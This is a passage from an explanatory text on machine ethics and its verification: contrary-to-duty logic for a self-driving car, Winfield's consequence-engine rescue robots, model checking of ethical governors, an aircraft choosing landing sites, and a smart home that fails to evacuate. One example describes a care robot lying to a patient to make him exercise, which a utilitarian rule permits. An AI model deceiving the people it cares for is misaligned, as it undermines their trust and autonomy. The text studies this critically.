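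Statements 2 and 3 put the "ought" in different places, so one possible fix is to write them the same way. If statement 3 becomes Ought(c → s), line 7 no longer follows and the contradiction disappears. But line 6 remains, so the software still derives that the car ought not to stay put after a collision, the opposite of what statement 3 was meant to require. The new statement 3 also adds nothing, because it already follows from statement 1. In this logic, if there ought to be no collision, then for any action, it ought to be that if there is a collision, the car takes that action.

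If statement 2 becomes ¬c → Ought(¬s), line 6 no longer follows and the car correctly stays put. The objection is that the new statement 2 follows from statement 4 alone, since an "if" with a false condition counts as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that in many such logics the statements either contradict each other or fail some other plausible test, such as being independent of one another.

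An engineer could tolerate that objection, but there is also a practical one. A car has many reasons to stay put besides a collision, such as a red light or a police officer's signal. If the rule for driving on has to list them all, somebody must rewrite it whenever a new reason turns up.

Defeasible rules avoid this. A defeasible rule holds by default, and a stronger rule can override it. Rule 7 in the Nao program already worked in a similar way, since it inferred possible harm unless an exception was on record. With ⇒ for "normally implies", the car's rules become:

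Rule A: ⇒ Ought(¬s)

Rule B: c ⇒ Ought(s)

Priority: B overrides A.

Without a collision, only rule A applies, and the car drives on. After a collision, both rules apply and conflict. The software uses their priority to derive Ought(s) and discard Ought(¬s) before the two can form a contradiction. An engineer can add a rule for red lights, with its own priority, without changing rule A.

B ranks above A because of what is still possible after the collision. *On Chisholm's paradox* gives the usual lesson that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one, not on what happens in a perfect world. In a perfect world, the Cruise car never hits anyone and drives on. But from where it stood 1.78 seconds after the impact, the best world it could reach was one in which it didn't move.

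Rule B overrides rule A but must not override the ban on collisions. When the Nao's operator promised to catch it, the promise created an exception. Walking forward no longer counted as dangerous, so the robot broke no rule by walking. A collision, however, violates the ban, which still applies afterwards, so hitting one person does not permit the car to hit another. A program that treated every contrary-to-duty rule as an exception would not distinguish these cases and would have no record of the violation.

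Defeasible rules are one of several proposed solutions to the paradox, and logicians haven't agreed on any. Other solutions attach each obligation to a time, so that "do not collide" and "stay put" apply at different moments, which suits a car well. Thomason argues that no single solution exists, because the paradox combines several problems about what "ought" means.

No such contradiction caused the Cruise crash. The software matched each type of collision to a manoeuvre, so it always had one to perform. Defeasible rules would not have corrected the software's mistaken detection of a side impact. They would make it easy to add exceptions to rule B, some of them sensible, such as "if you have stopped on a railway crossing, move off it". But every exception, including the one for pulling over after a side impact, depends on another fact that the software has to get right just after a crash,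 when its sensors may be blocked.

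## A robot that blocks a person's path to prevent a fall

A robot that stands still satisfies every version of the collision rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved. But it would also let a person nearby walk into a hole, when getting in the way might prevent the fall and cause only a bump. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that overrides its rule against collisions in such a case. They tested it in an arena with a virtual hole, using other robots in place of people.

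### Simulating each action before moving

The robot's governor is a program called a consequence engine. It contains a simulator of the kind engineers commonly use to try out robot software before they run it on a real machine. The engine runs alongside the robot's normal controller and repeats these steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of anyone else nearby.
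2. The engine takes one possible action and simulates what would happen to everyone if the robot performed it.
3. It scores the predicted outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for the robot and once for the human. A low-speed collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10.
4. When it has scored every action, it applies a rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller, which selects what to do.

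Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it allows only the actions with the lowest score for the human.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | Predicted outcome |
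|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls |

The human's scores differ, so the second branch applies. Only "ahead right" has the lowest human score, 4, so the robot chooses it and drives into the human's path. Two other actions would have kept the robot perfectly safe, but this branch doesn't use the robot's own score.

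Leaving out the robot's score can let the robot drive into the hole without making the human any safer. Suppose the human is walking past the hole instead of towards it, close enough that "ahead right" would still cause a collision. The human's scores are then 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they differ, the second branch applies again and allows all three actions that score 0 for the human, including "ahead", which sends the robot into the hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wrote a version that avoids this. It first keeps the actions best for the human and then, among those, the ones best for the robot.

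### A rule or a weighted sum

Dennis and colleagues explain that the real robot's software gave each action a single score instead of running the two-branch rule. The score was a weighted sum of four things: how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it put a human in danger, and how close it took the robot to the humans. The robot performed the action with the highest score.

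A simplified sum shows when the two methods agree. Leave out the goal, give the human's score a weight w, and let the lowest total win:

total = robot's score + w × human's score

With w = 1, the four actions in the table total 10, 20, 8 and 10, so a robot using the sum would also choose "ahead right", which has the lowest total. Now suppose the robot can only save the human by falling into the hole itself. That action scores 10 for the robot and 4 for the human, a total of 14, compared with 10 for standing still. A robot using the sum would stand still and let the human fall, while one using the rule would still rescue the human.

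A larger weight removes the disagreement. The smallest gap between two possible human scores is 4, and the largest gap between two robot scores is 10. If w is above 2.5, 4w is greater than 10, so no benefit to the robot can outweigh any harm to the human in the sum. Dennis and colleagues report that the original robot used weights with this effect. An engineer who later changed the weights, perhaps to get the robot to its goal faster, could bring the disagreement back without changing anything that looks like a moral rule.

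### One human in danger

The experiment used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a square hole 60 centimetres wide. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead, swerved away from anything its infrared sensors detected at close range, and could not detect the hole.

A's sensors couldn't detect the hole either. The researchers entered its position in the software, cameras around the arena tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations and communicated with A by WiFi. So the experiment didn't test how A would act with missing facts, the problem that let M1 knock over the red tower.

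Every half second, the engine restarted its simulation from the robots' current positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half second. Winfield and colleagues used this capacity to simulate about 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. In each action, A drove to a different point on a grid, and some of the points lay inside the hole.

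In the first trial A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. It avoided the hole every time. In the second trial H drove towards the hole. A set off for its goal as before, but turned aside and cut across H's path once the simulation predicted that H would fall. H's obstacle avoidance made it swerve away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. This worked in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

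The engine predicted that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed. H's actual motion differed slightly, but the error mattered little because the engine corrected it twice a second as A came closer.

The table makes the rescue look rougher than it was. Winfield explained in his 2025 talk that the score of 4 stood for ordinary obstacle avoidance, with no collision. The second trial shows that a robot can leave its own route in time to help somebody else, but not that it can safely bump into a person. It also relies on a stand-in for the person that swerves automatically, whereas somebody looking at a phone might walk straight into the robot and trip over it.

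### Two humans in danger

The third trial added H2, a second stand-in. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole and both faced it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A saved at least one of them in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%. In total, it saved 22 out of 66 people, an average of two in every three runs. In the second trial, with only one person to save, it had succeeded in every run. Adding a second person in danger thus reduced the number of people saved per run.

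A had enough time to reach H or H2 even in the runs where both fell. Winfield saw in the videos that A started towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost so much time that it reached neither. He calls this dithering. It happens because the engine scores every action again each half second and keeps no record of its last choice, so when H and H2 are in equal danger, a tiny shift in position can reverse the ranking. In one run the engine predicted danger for both after 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds A could no longer save either.

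The successful runs depended on chance. Physical robots never start in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted danger for one robot before the other. A went to that robot first, and in three runs it still had time to help the other.

An obvious remedy is to store the first choice and stick to it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) describe this as "just as bad" in their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, but that is hard to accept in this arena. If A had done this and reached the chosen person every time, it would have saved 33 people instead of 22. It could still have made the double rescues if the commitment ended once the first person was safe.

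Commitment works less well when people don't move as predicted. If H turns away from the hole unaided, a committed robot keeps driving towards someone who no longer needs help, and H2 falls in. Starting afresh every half second causes the dithering, but it also lets A correct wrong predictions. A compromise would keep the first choice until that person is safe or out of reach, or until the other person's danger is greater by a fixed margin. The 2014 trials tested neither remedy.

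A robot that commits to saving one person still needs a way to choose which one. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had already written one. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces an exact tie picks at random and then sticks to its choice. A random choice treats both people equally, and it would have served them better than A's program did. The engineers' decision to leave out a rule still determined what happened in a tie, and both people fell in 14 runs.

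### Harm by action and harm by omission

The four-action table shows how much difference the "through inaction" clause in Asimov's First Law makes. The ban on injury alone forbids only "ahead right", the one action in which the robot touches the human. The inaction clause also forbids the other three, including standing still, because they let the human fall. With every action forbidden, a governor that can only remove options is no longer enough. The software has to compare harms, so the consequence engine needs scores.

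The scores don't depend on who causes the harm, so a fall counts as 10 whether the robot pushed the human or stood nearby. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and an engineer could include this belief by multiplying any harm the robot causes by a factor k. "Ahead right" would then score 4k for the human, against 10 for standing still, so the robot would intervene only if k were below 2.5. Without such a factor, a robot that adds up everyone's scores would also drive into a bystander if that prevented someone else's fall.

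Susan and Michael Anderson defend causing a small harm to prevent a large one. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a joint reply by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, they give the example of a robot looking after a young child. The robot might be right to push the child over if he is about to run in front of a speeding car. This is an easy case because the danger is nearly certain and the injury from the push is minor by comparison.

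### How much the robot must predict

To avoid causing a collision, a robot has to predict its own movements and allow for the worst that others might do. To prevent a fall, it also has to predict what a person will do if it stays out of the way, and the person may have seen the hole. If the person would fall with probability p when the robot stands still, then standing still has an expected score of 10p for the human, while blocking the path scores 4. Lower scores are better, so the robot should block the path only when p is above 0.4. The printed rule does not include p and treats the simulation's prediction as certain, so the robot would bump people who were about to stop at the edge anyway.

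Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, acknowledge that a general model of human behaviour is "a daunting challenge". They expect narrower models to be feasible, such as models of workers in a factory hall or of other road users. To show what a better model could do, they describe a person running down a corridor with a package for room 221. If opening the door to that room is dangerous, a robot that predicts only her next few steps will react late, while one that works out where she is taking the package could warn her in the corridor.

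More detailed predictions take more computing time, which leaves less for comparing actions. The 2014 robot was limited to 300 simulated seconds, so looking 20 seconds ahead instead of 10 would have cut the number of actions it could compare from about 30 to 15.

These limits also kept the duty to prevent harm manageable, because A had to consider only one kind of harm, in one small area, during the next 10 seconds. Without them, A would roam in search of harm to prevent, like Moor's household robots.

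Van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss Scheutz's claim that almost any everyday situation can become morally charged, because a robot's action or inaction may harm someone. They ask whether harm means only physical injury. Stolen personal data can lead to blackmail or a refused mortgage, and if that counts as harm, a fridge or kettle with an internet connection would need moral reasoning too. They reject that conclusion as untenable. The same question about what counts as harm arises for any robot with a duty to prevent it. The robot's designer has to list the harms that count, and it is hard to justify where the list should end. If the list includes only falls, the robot is allowed to ignore other harms, such as blackmail.

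The duty also needs an exception for people who accept a risk. If a repair worker has to climb into the hole, A's software would predict a fall and block the way every time. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a gravely weakened patient of sound judgement who decides to stop eating, but whose care robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. Fossa argues that this raises a moral issue even though the robot is safe. A robot whose consequence engine scored only physical harm would keep feeding her, since the scores would not take her decision into account.

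### Is this ethics?

Winfield answers the objection that such a robot is merely safe by pointing to its designers' good intentions. Ben Byford, one of his co-authors on the reply, partly disagrees, because a system that learns its behaviour from data may be too opaque for anyone to find an intention in its workings, however good its designers' motives were. This opacity would limit Winfield's answer for robots with learned controllers, but not for the e-puck, whose weights people chose by hand.

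Winfield answered the title question of his Robohub post *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) with "not very". He quoted the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought the robot could count as ethical in a limited sense. She reasoned that almost any plausible moral theory gives some importance to consequences, so a robot that considers them takes account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't tell which action is right overall. Winfield classed the robot as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, but also called it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow its hard-coded rules and can't justify what it does.

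The classification fits the two-branch rule better than the software that ran. A program that contains the instruction "choose the lowest score for the human" represents a moral rule, whereas a weighted sum expresses the human's priority only as the relative size of two numbers, much like the threshold in the corridor robot. The robot also learned nothing from 14 runs in which both people fell, and its program stayed the same. Calling the robot ethical is reasonable if that means it used predictions about someone else's welfare to choose an action, but misleading if it suggests moral judgement.

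### From e-pucks to humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to two Naos, the humanoid robots that Briggs and Scheutz also used. One represented the human. The other had an "Ethical Layer", a separate program that checks the actions its ordinary controller proposes. The program simulates each action using models of the robot, the human and the surroundings, then uses the predicted results to give the action a single desirability score.

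The arena had two small tables as destinations, and the researchers could mark either one as dangerous. The stand-in could also tell the other robot aloud to go to one of them, so obedience and self-protection now mattered as well as preventing harm. In four experiments the Ethical Layer kept the stand-in from harm, though again only in simple scenes and with a robot in place of a human.

According to the earlier version of the paper, keeping the layer separate lets engineers check it independently of the rest of the robot and lets it block a bad action just before the robot performs it. The design also includes a module that explains the robot's decisions to untrained people. For example, it could tell someone that the robot stopped her from entering a room because the room was dangerous. Such explanations would address part of the "zombie" problem. Winfield later wrote that an elderly person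 should be able to ask a care robot, "what would you do if I fell down?"

### Winfield's change of view

Until 2014, Winfield thought it was impossible to build a robot that could choose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind when he realised that a simulator inside the robot could supply the predictions. In 2015 he saw "huge potential for good" in explicit ethical agents, and the slides from that year include the question of whether there is a moral duty to try to build them.

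Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found that the machinery that lets a robot protect people can also serve harmful ends. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure. He questioned whether safety-critical machines such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all, since unscrupulous people might compromise the rules. He thought engineering alone could not rule this out, and that humans must always remain responsible for a robot's behaviour.

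He also changed his mind about adjustable settings. In 2016 he and Vanderelst listed the option of different ethical settings for different users as an advantage of a separate layer. Two years later he counted such settings among the risks and thought it best if users couldn't change them. Locking the settings protects against misuse, but then Fossa's patient couldn't tell her robot to respect her decision unless the manufacturer had provided for it.

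The argument is stronger against selling such robots than against studying them. In the 2019 reply, Winfield described his work as a scientific attempt to learn whether moral behaviour can be modelled on a computer, and remained sceptical about using the results in the real world. In his 2025 talk, whose title says that we "probably shouldn't" make ethical robots, he treated ethical standards for the people who build and use robots as the much more pressing task. These doubts leave out the risk of not building such robots. A robot without a consequence engine can't end up acting against the person it was meant to protect in this particular way, but it also won't stop anyone from falling into a hole, and no field trial has compared the two risks.

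If robots with explicit ethics ever became practical, Winfield would want a public consultation first, then tougher verification and validation than other robots face. The 33 runs with two people show why, since the robot had succeeded in every earlier run and its tendency to dither appeared only when the researchers, feeling the paper needed something more, added a third robot.

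## Checking a robot's moral choices by searching every case

Trials like those with the e-pucks cover only the situations the tester sets up. Model checking searches every possible run in a simplified version of the world for one that breaks a stated property.

### Four cases on paper

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A robot's decision program has two rules:

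- If you believe there is an obstacle, stop.
- If you believe there is a path, follow it.

To "believe" something here means only that the program has stored it as true, so a belief is a predicate like ObstacleAhead in the corridor. The property to check is that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. Two beliefs, each present or absent, make four cases:

| Obstacle? | Path? | What the program does | Does the property hold? |
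|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Yes |
| No | Yes | Follows the path | Yes |
| Yes | No | Stops | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Depends on which rule comes first | Only if the program stops |

In the last case, both rules apply. If the program takes the first applicable rule in its list, it stops. If someone swaps the two rules, the program follows the path towards the obstacle, and the checker reports this case as a counterexample. Testing only the other three cases would miss this error.

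The property covers only the attempt to stop, so the result would still hold if the brakes failed or the sensor missed the obstacle.

A working robot keeps making decisions, so the checker has to follow whole sequences of them. It supplies one set of beliefs, runs the program, supplies the next set, and so on. When it reaches a state it has already examined, it goes back to the last point where the beliefs could have been different and tries another set. The search is sure to end only if the number of states is finite, and each extra yes-or-no belief can double that number. Twenty such beliefs allow more than a million combinations. The theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used avoids this problem by keeping speeds and distances as symbols.

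### The hole experiment on a grid

A robot in a real arena can stand in infinitely many places, so in their 2015 study Dennis and colleagues replaced Winfield's arena with a 5-by-5 grid. They rewrote the consequence engine for AJPF, a model checker that runs the program itself instead of a separate description of it. They built the whole prototype in less than a week.

The hole is the central square. The robot and two humans, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

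The engine predicts the outcome of every move the robot could make, then filters the moves twice, first for the humans and then for the robot. Each filter adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes and keeps only the moves with the lowest total.

From the remaining moves, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. If best(x, A) stands for the moves in A with the lowest total for x, the filter is:

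best(robot, best(humans, A))

The engine adds up the harm to all humans, so its choice can depend on how many people are in the way. In the e-puck experiment, a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10. With these scores, the robot would bump into two people (8) to keep one person from falling, but it would let that person fall if it had to bump into three (12). The engine also applies its two filters in a strict order. As Dennis and colleagues point out, it therefore can't express a rule that lets a robot come slightly too close to a human when that is the only way to avoid its own destruction.

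### What they could and could not prove

AJPF confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal, but not that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes they do. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and a human about to step into it, and a robot that moves in a straight line would fall in before reaching the human.

Dennis and colleagues then narrowed the claim to cases in which a rescue is possible. They added two statements to the simulation, one for when a human is in danger and one for when the robot has a safe path to that human, and proved the following for H1:

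□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

The square means "always", and B(r, p) means that robot r believes p. At any moment, then, if the robot believes that H1 is in danger and believes that it has a path to H1, it never afterwards comes to believe that H1 has fallen into the hole. (In the printed formula the first square covers only the part before the arrow, but the explanation beside it calls for this reading.)

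Every part of this property concerns the robot's beliefs. A robot with a dead camera satisfies it, since it never believes that anyone is in danger or has fallen. Dennis's slides shorten the conclusion to "the human doesn't fall in the hole". The shorter wording is harmless on the grid, where the simulation supplies the facts, but in a building one statement can be true and the other false whenever the robot's information is wrong.

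Dennis and colleagues also proved the property for H2, although they wouldn't necessarily have expected it to hold for both humans, because the robot can save only one if both step towards the hole at once. Before the humans move, the robot has no sign that they are in danger, so it first goes to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. Whenever both humans then need help, the hole is between the robot and H2. The robot therefore has no path to H2, which makes the condition in the formula false, so the property holds whatever happens to H2.

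To find out how often this happens, they exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never falls into the hole, but H2 does with a probability of 0.71875. The property is true of H2 and the proof is correct, but anyone who read only the formula would probably expect H2 to be much safer.

The robot's trip to the far corner also exposes a weakness in the engine. It simulates one action at a time, so it can't reject a move that harms nobody now but leaves only harmful moves later. Dennis and colleagues list this among the system's limits.

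The grid's probabilities don't carry over to the e-pucks. Both people fell in 14 of the 33 runs in the arena, which never happens on the grid because H1 is always safe there. The robot can also cross the grid in a single step, so it loses no time by switching from one person to the other, and even a complete search could not have found the dithering.

Dennis and colleagues got a more general result by checking the engine without a grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human is in a collision, the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. AJPF searched them all and confirmed two properties:

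- If the selected action lets the human fall, so does every other action.
- If the selected action sends the robot into the hole, every other action either does the same or harms the human.

These results hold wherever the robot and the humans are standing. They show that the filter applies the intended priorities to the predictions it receives, but not that those predictions are accurate.

### Asimov's laws as a ranking

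The e-pucks never ran the program that AJPF checked in 2015. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, came closer to checking what a robot actually runs. They wrote a governor in Python, used it to control a Nao robot, and had software translate its rules into a model for the checker.

The governor uses Asimov's laws to choose among tasks. A task is a place to which the robot could walk. For each task a simulation predicts how far the human and the robot will end up from danger, and how far the robot will be from its objective. When a human has given an order, the governor compares any two tasks in this sequence:

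1. First Law: which task keeps the human further from danger?
2. Second Law: which task brings the robot closer to where the human told it to go?
3. Third Law: which task keeps the robot further from danger?

It moves down the list only if the two tasks tie, which happens when both are good enough. In most of the experiments, for example, a task was good enough for the human if it kept them at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. Extra rules about walking distance and waiting time settle any remaining ties.

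Under this ranking, the robot walks up to a dangerous object when a human orders it to, whereas the Nao at Tufts refused to walk off the edge of the desk. In another experiment, a second Nao stood in for the human and gave the same order while heading for the dangerous object. The robot blocked the second Nao's way before obeying. Bremner and colleagues describe one trial of each experiment, which they say is representative of several.

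### Every combination of rankings

The checker doesn't need distances. Comparing two tasks under one law has only three possible results: task 1 is better, task 2 is better, or they tie. Three laws therefore give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, not counting the extra rules. Three tasks make three pairs to compare under each law, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations.

The search with two tasks covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute per property. Bremner and colleagues stopped the search with three tasks after a week.

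Many of the 19,683 combinations are impossible. For example, task 1 can't keep the human further from danger than task 2 if task 2 keeps the human further away than task 3, and task 3 further than task 1. No task is best in a circular ranking like this, so the governor selects none. When Bremner and colleagues tried to prove that the governor always selects a task, the checker soon found one of these circular cases.

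Once they had excluded the circles, the search finished. It covered 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours for each of the three laws. Excluding the circles required an assumption about how the comparisons behave, which they support with informal proofs. They also point to a method for monitoring such assumptions while the robot runs, much as ModelPlex does for the ground robots.

The result for the Third Law shows what such a proof is good for. Suppose the governor selects task 1 although task 2 would have been safer for the robot. Let Better₃(t2, t1) mean that task 2 is better than task 1 under the Third Law, and likewise for the other laws. The property is:

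□((B(current(t1)) ∧ Better₃(t2, t1)) → (Better₁(t1, t2) ∨ Better₂(t1, t2)))

So if the governor breaks the Third Law, every task safer for the robot must have been worse under the First or Second Law. Someone who finds the robot damaged next to the dangerous object could infer that the governor predicted that every safer task would put the human in more danger or take the robot further from where the human had sent it. The governor also logs its beliefs and comparisons, so an investigator could look up which reason applied.

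In one place, the formula that Bremner and colleagues printed for this law compares the human's danger, while their explanation compares the robot's. This is presumably a misprint. But a checker proves exactly the formula it is given, so a similar mistake in the input would produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The proof does not cover the thresholds. If an engineer set the human's threshold to zero metres by mistake, every task would count as good enough for the human, and the First Law would never affect the robot's choice. All the properties would still hold, because they concern the results of the comparisons and not how the program arrives at them.

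In the rescue trials, the robot also had five tasks to choose from (the two objects in the room and three points on the human's path), while the checker's search covered at most three. Each property compares only two tasks at a time, so adding a fourth and a fifth is unlikely to make a property fail. But this is an informal argument, and the exhaustive search was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

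### Where should a pilotless aircraft land?

Asimov's laws are one fixed ranking of principles. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a program they developed that accepts any ranked list of principles and uses it to choose among plans. Their test case was a pilotless aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that the design treats normal flight as ethical by default and uses the principles only in exceptional circumstances, when the aircraft needs a new plan and its planning software proposes several.

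For an emergency landing there are four principles, listed here from the most to the least serious to violate:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage yourself.
4. Do not damage property.

According to Dennis's slides, plan P is worse than plan Q if P violates a principle and Q violates none. P is also worse if, leaving aside the principles that both violate, P's worst violation is more serious than Q's, or if their worst violations are equally serious but P violates more principles.

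Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the four landing sites:

| Landing site | Principle violated | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Best |
| Empty public road | Property | Tied for second |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property | Tied for second |
| Field with people in it | People | Last |

The checker varied which of the four sites were available, which gives 15 combinations with at least one place to land. In eight of them the empty field is available, and the aircraft lands there. In six the empty field is unavailable but the road or the power-line field is available, and the aircraft takes one of those. In the last combination only the field with people is left, and the aircraft lands there because it has no better plan.

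The tie is a little uncomfortable because landing among the power lines could damage infrastructure and objects on the ground, possibly including other aircraft, while landing on the road risks only infrastructure. The ranking doesn't favor the road, since each landing counts as one violation of the property principle however much damage it could do.

The four sites also test very little of the ranking. None involves harm to an animal or a violation of the principle about the aircraft itself, so swapping those two principles by mistake would have left all 15 results the same. The scenario confirms only the uncontroversial judgment that harming people is worse than damaging property.

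Dennis's slides also include a more complex scenario on a runway. If the aircraft turns left, it damages itself and airport equipment. If it turns right, it damages itself and may hit people. If it continues, it may hit an aircraft with a crew. It turns left. When the program compares left with right, it ignores the damage to the aircraft itself, which occurs either way, and compares only the damage to equipment with the risk of hitting people.

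In each scenario, the program is given the facts. The planner labels each plan with the principles it would violate, and the program reasons from those labels. Dennis and Fisher observed in 2018 that case studies of explicit ethical reasoning either use very simple methods to establish the facts or take them from an "oracle", a source that supplies the right answer. Briggs objected to this when he invented M1 and its soda cans. If the planner labels a field as empty while a hiker is asleep in the long grass, the aircraft lands on the hiker and the proof remains valid. The 2016 abstract includes the necessary qualification that the program picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

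### Right program, right rules

In 2024, Dennis and Fisher looked back on this work and sorted the properties they had checked into two kinds. The first kind, roughly verification, concerns whether the program implements its rules correctly, which usually means that it always selects the least bad option according to those rules. The second, roughly validation, concerns whether the rules themselves are right, which is tested by checking that they lead to the expected choice in particular scenarios.

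The search through Asimov's laws belongs to the first kind. So does one of the aircraft searches, in which the plans had no names and the checker tried every combination of violated principles. Such a search can find a faulty comparison anywhere in the program, including cases that no engineer would think of testing, but it can't detect a bad ranking. If Bremner and colleagues had entered the laws in reverse order, so that the robot protected itself first and humans last, they could have proved the corresponding properties just as easily. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that they did not check whether the ranking matched what the people concerned valued.

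The landing sites are an example of the second kind of check, in which someone first decides what the aircraft ought to do and then checks whether it does so. This can reveal a mistaken ranking only if someone thinks of a scenario where the ranking makes a difference. The check also needs an agreed right answer to compare with the program's choice. People largely agree about landing on a crowd when an empty field is free, but not about many versions of the runaway trolley problem, where small changes in the description alter their judgements.

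Dennis and Fisher argue that rules need validation even if the people affected have read and approved them. They base this on their own experience with a smart home, whose rules looked sensible to the people who wrote them but still produced a choice that nobody wanted. Dennis's slides add an intermediate, low-effort safeguard that she calls sanity checking, which means proving that a few overriding safety requirements and legal limits hold whatever the rest of the rules imply. This would catch some of the worst mistakes without requiring agreement on the hard cases, though it would not settle any dilemma.

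### Practice in 2025 and 2026

These methods have not solved the problem for robots in general. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and three colleagues organised in 2024, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. Programs made of explicit rules are often easier to understand and verify, while machine-learned ones usually work better on large problems. The programs that Dennis, Bremner and their colleagues checked all consist of explicit rules.

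For systems that adapt to their users, Dennis and Fisher suggest software that would learn a person's priorities but store them as explicit rules. After each change, it would rerun the standard scenarios and flag any result that conflicts with accepted ethics. *Formal Raising* (2026) extends the idea of repeated checking to the whole development of an AI system. It also describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse the resulting behaviour. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) specifies, verifies and validates ethical decision models using Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes in which tokens move from place to place as events occur.

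Several of the workshop's case studies combine methods, because a search alone gives too little information about a physical machine. In one, a robot arm grasps debris in space. Researchers listed 20 requirements, such as making contact at the right point and avoiding collisions, and checked them by formal proof and with monitors during operation. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. In another study, a robot hands a person a table leg only if the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation-based testing and other techniques.

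The case closest to everyday life is the Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of high-level rules control how it moves, speaks and displays lights, and researchers applied model checking to its decisions. Residents can also create their own behaviours. A proof about the original rules no longer covers the robot once a resident adds a behaviour, so the researchers also provided support for verifying these additions.

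## A smart home that would not evacuate in a fire

Dennis and Fisher came to distrust approved rules because their own program would not evacuate a smart home during a fire at night. A smart home is a house in which software controls the lights and other equipment, and this program could turn on the lights or start an evacuation. People could not find the door in the dark, so an evacuation required the lights. But the designers had marked having the lights on as slightly bad, and the moral rule they had chosen forbids using something bad as a means to something good, so the program could not turn on the lights to get people out.

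### The principle of double effect

The rule originated in Catholic theology and covers actions with both good and bad effects. Roughly, it allows harm as a side effect but never as a means. It permits someone to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, because saving the five does not require the one person's death.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned the principle of double effect into something a robot's software can check. Their software library, HERA, also contains other principles, including a utilitarian one that permits only the action with the highest total utility. In one example, a care robot tries to get Mr Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The utilitarian principle permits the lie, because his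 health has a utility of +5 and his false belief −1. Double effect forbids it, because the robot uses his false belief to get him to exercise.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, rebuilt HERA in 2021 as Juno, a version whose decisions a model checker can search. The smart home ran on Juno. In the wording of Dennis and Fisher, an action has to meet five conditions:

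1. The utility of the action itself is at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No negative consequence is a cause of a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The printed formulas differ from the wording above in two places. The formula for condition 2 requires a value greater than zero. The formula for condition 4 also rules out a negative cause of a neutral effect, whereas the original version by Lindner and colleagues rules out only bad means to good effects. The check below follows the wording, not the formulas.

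### What counts as a cause

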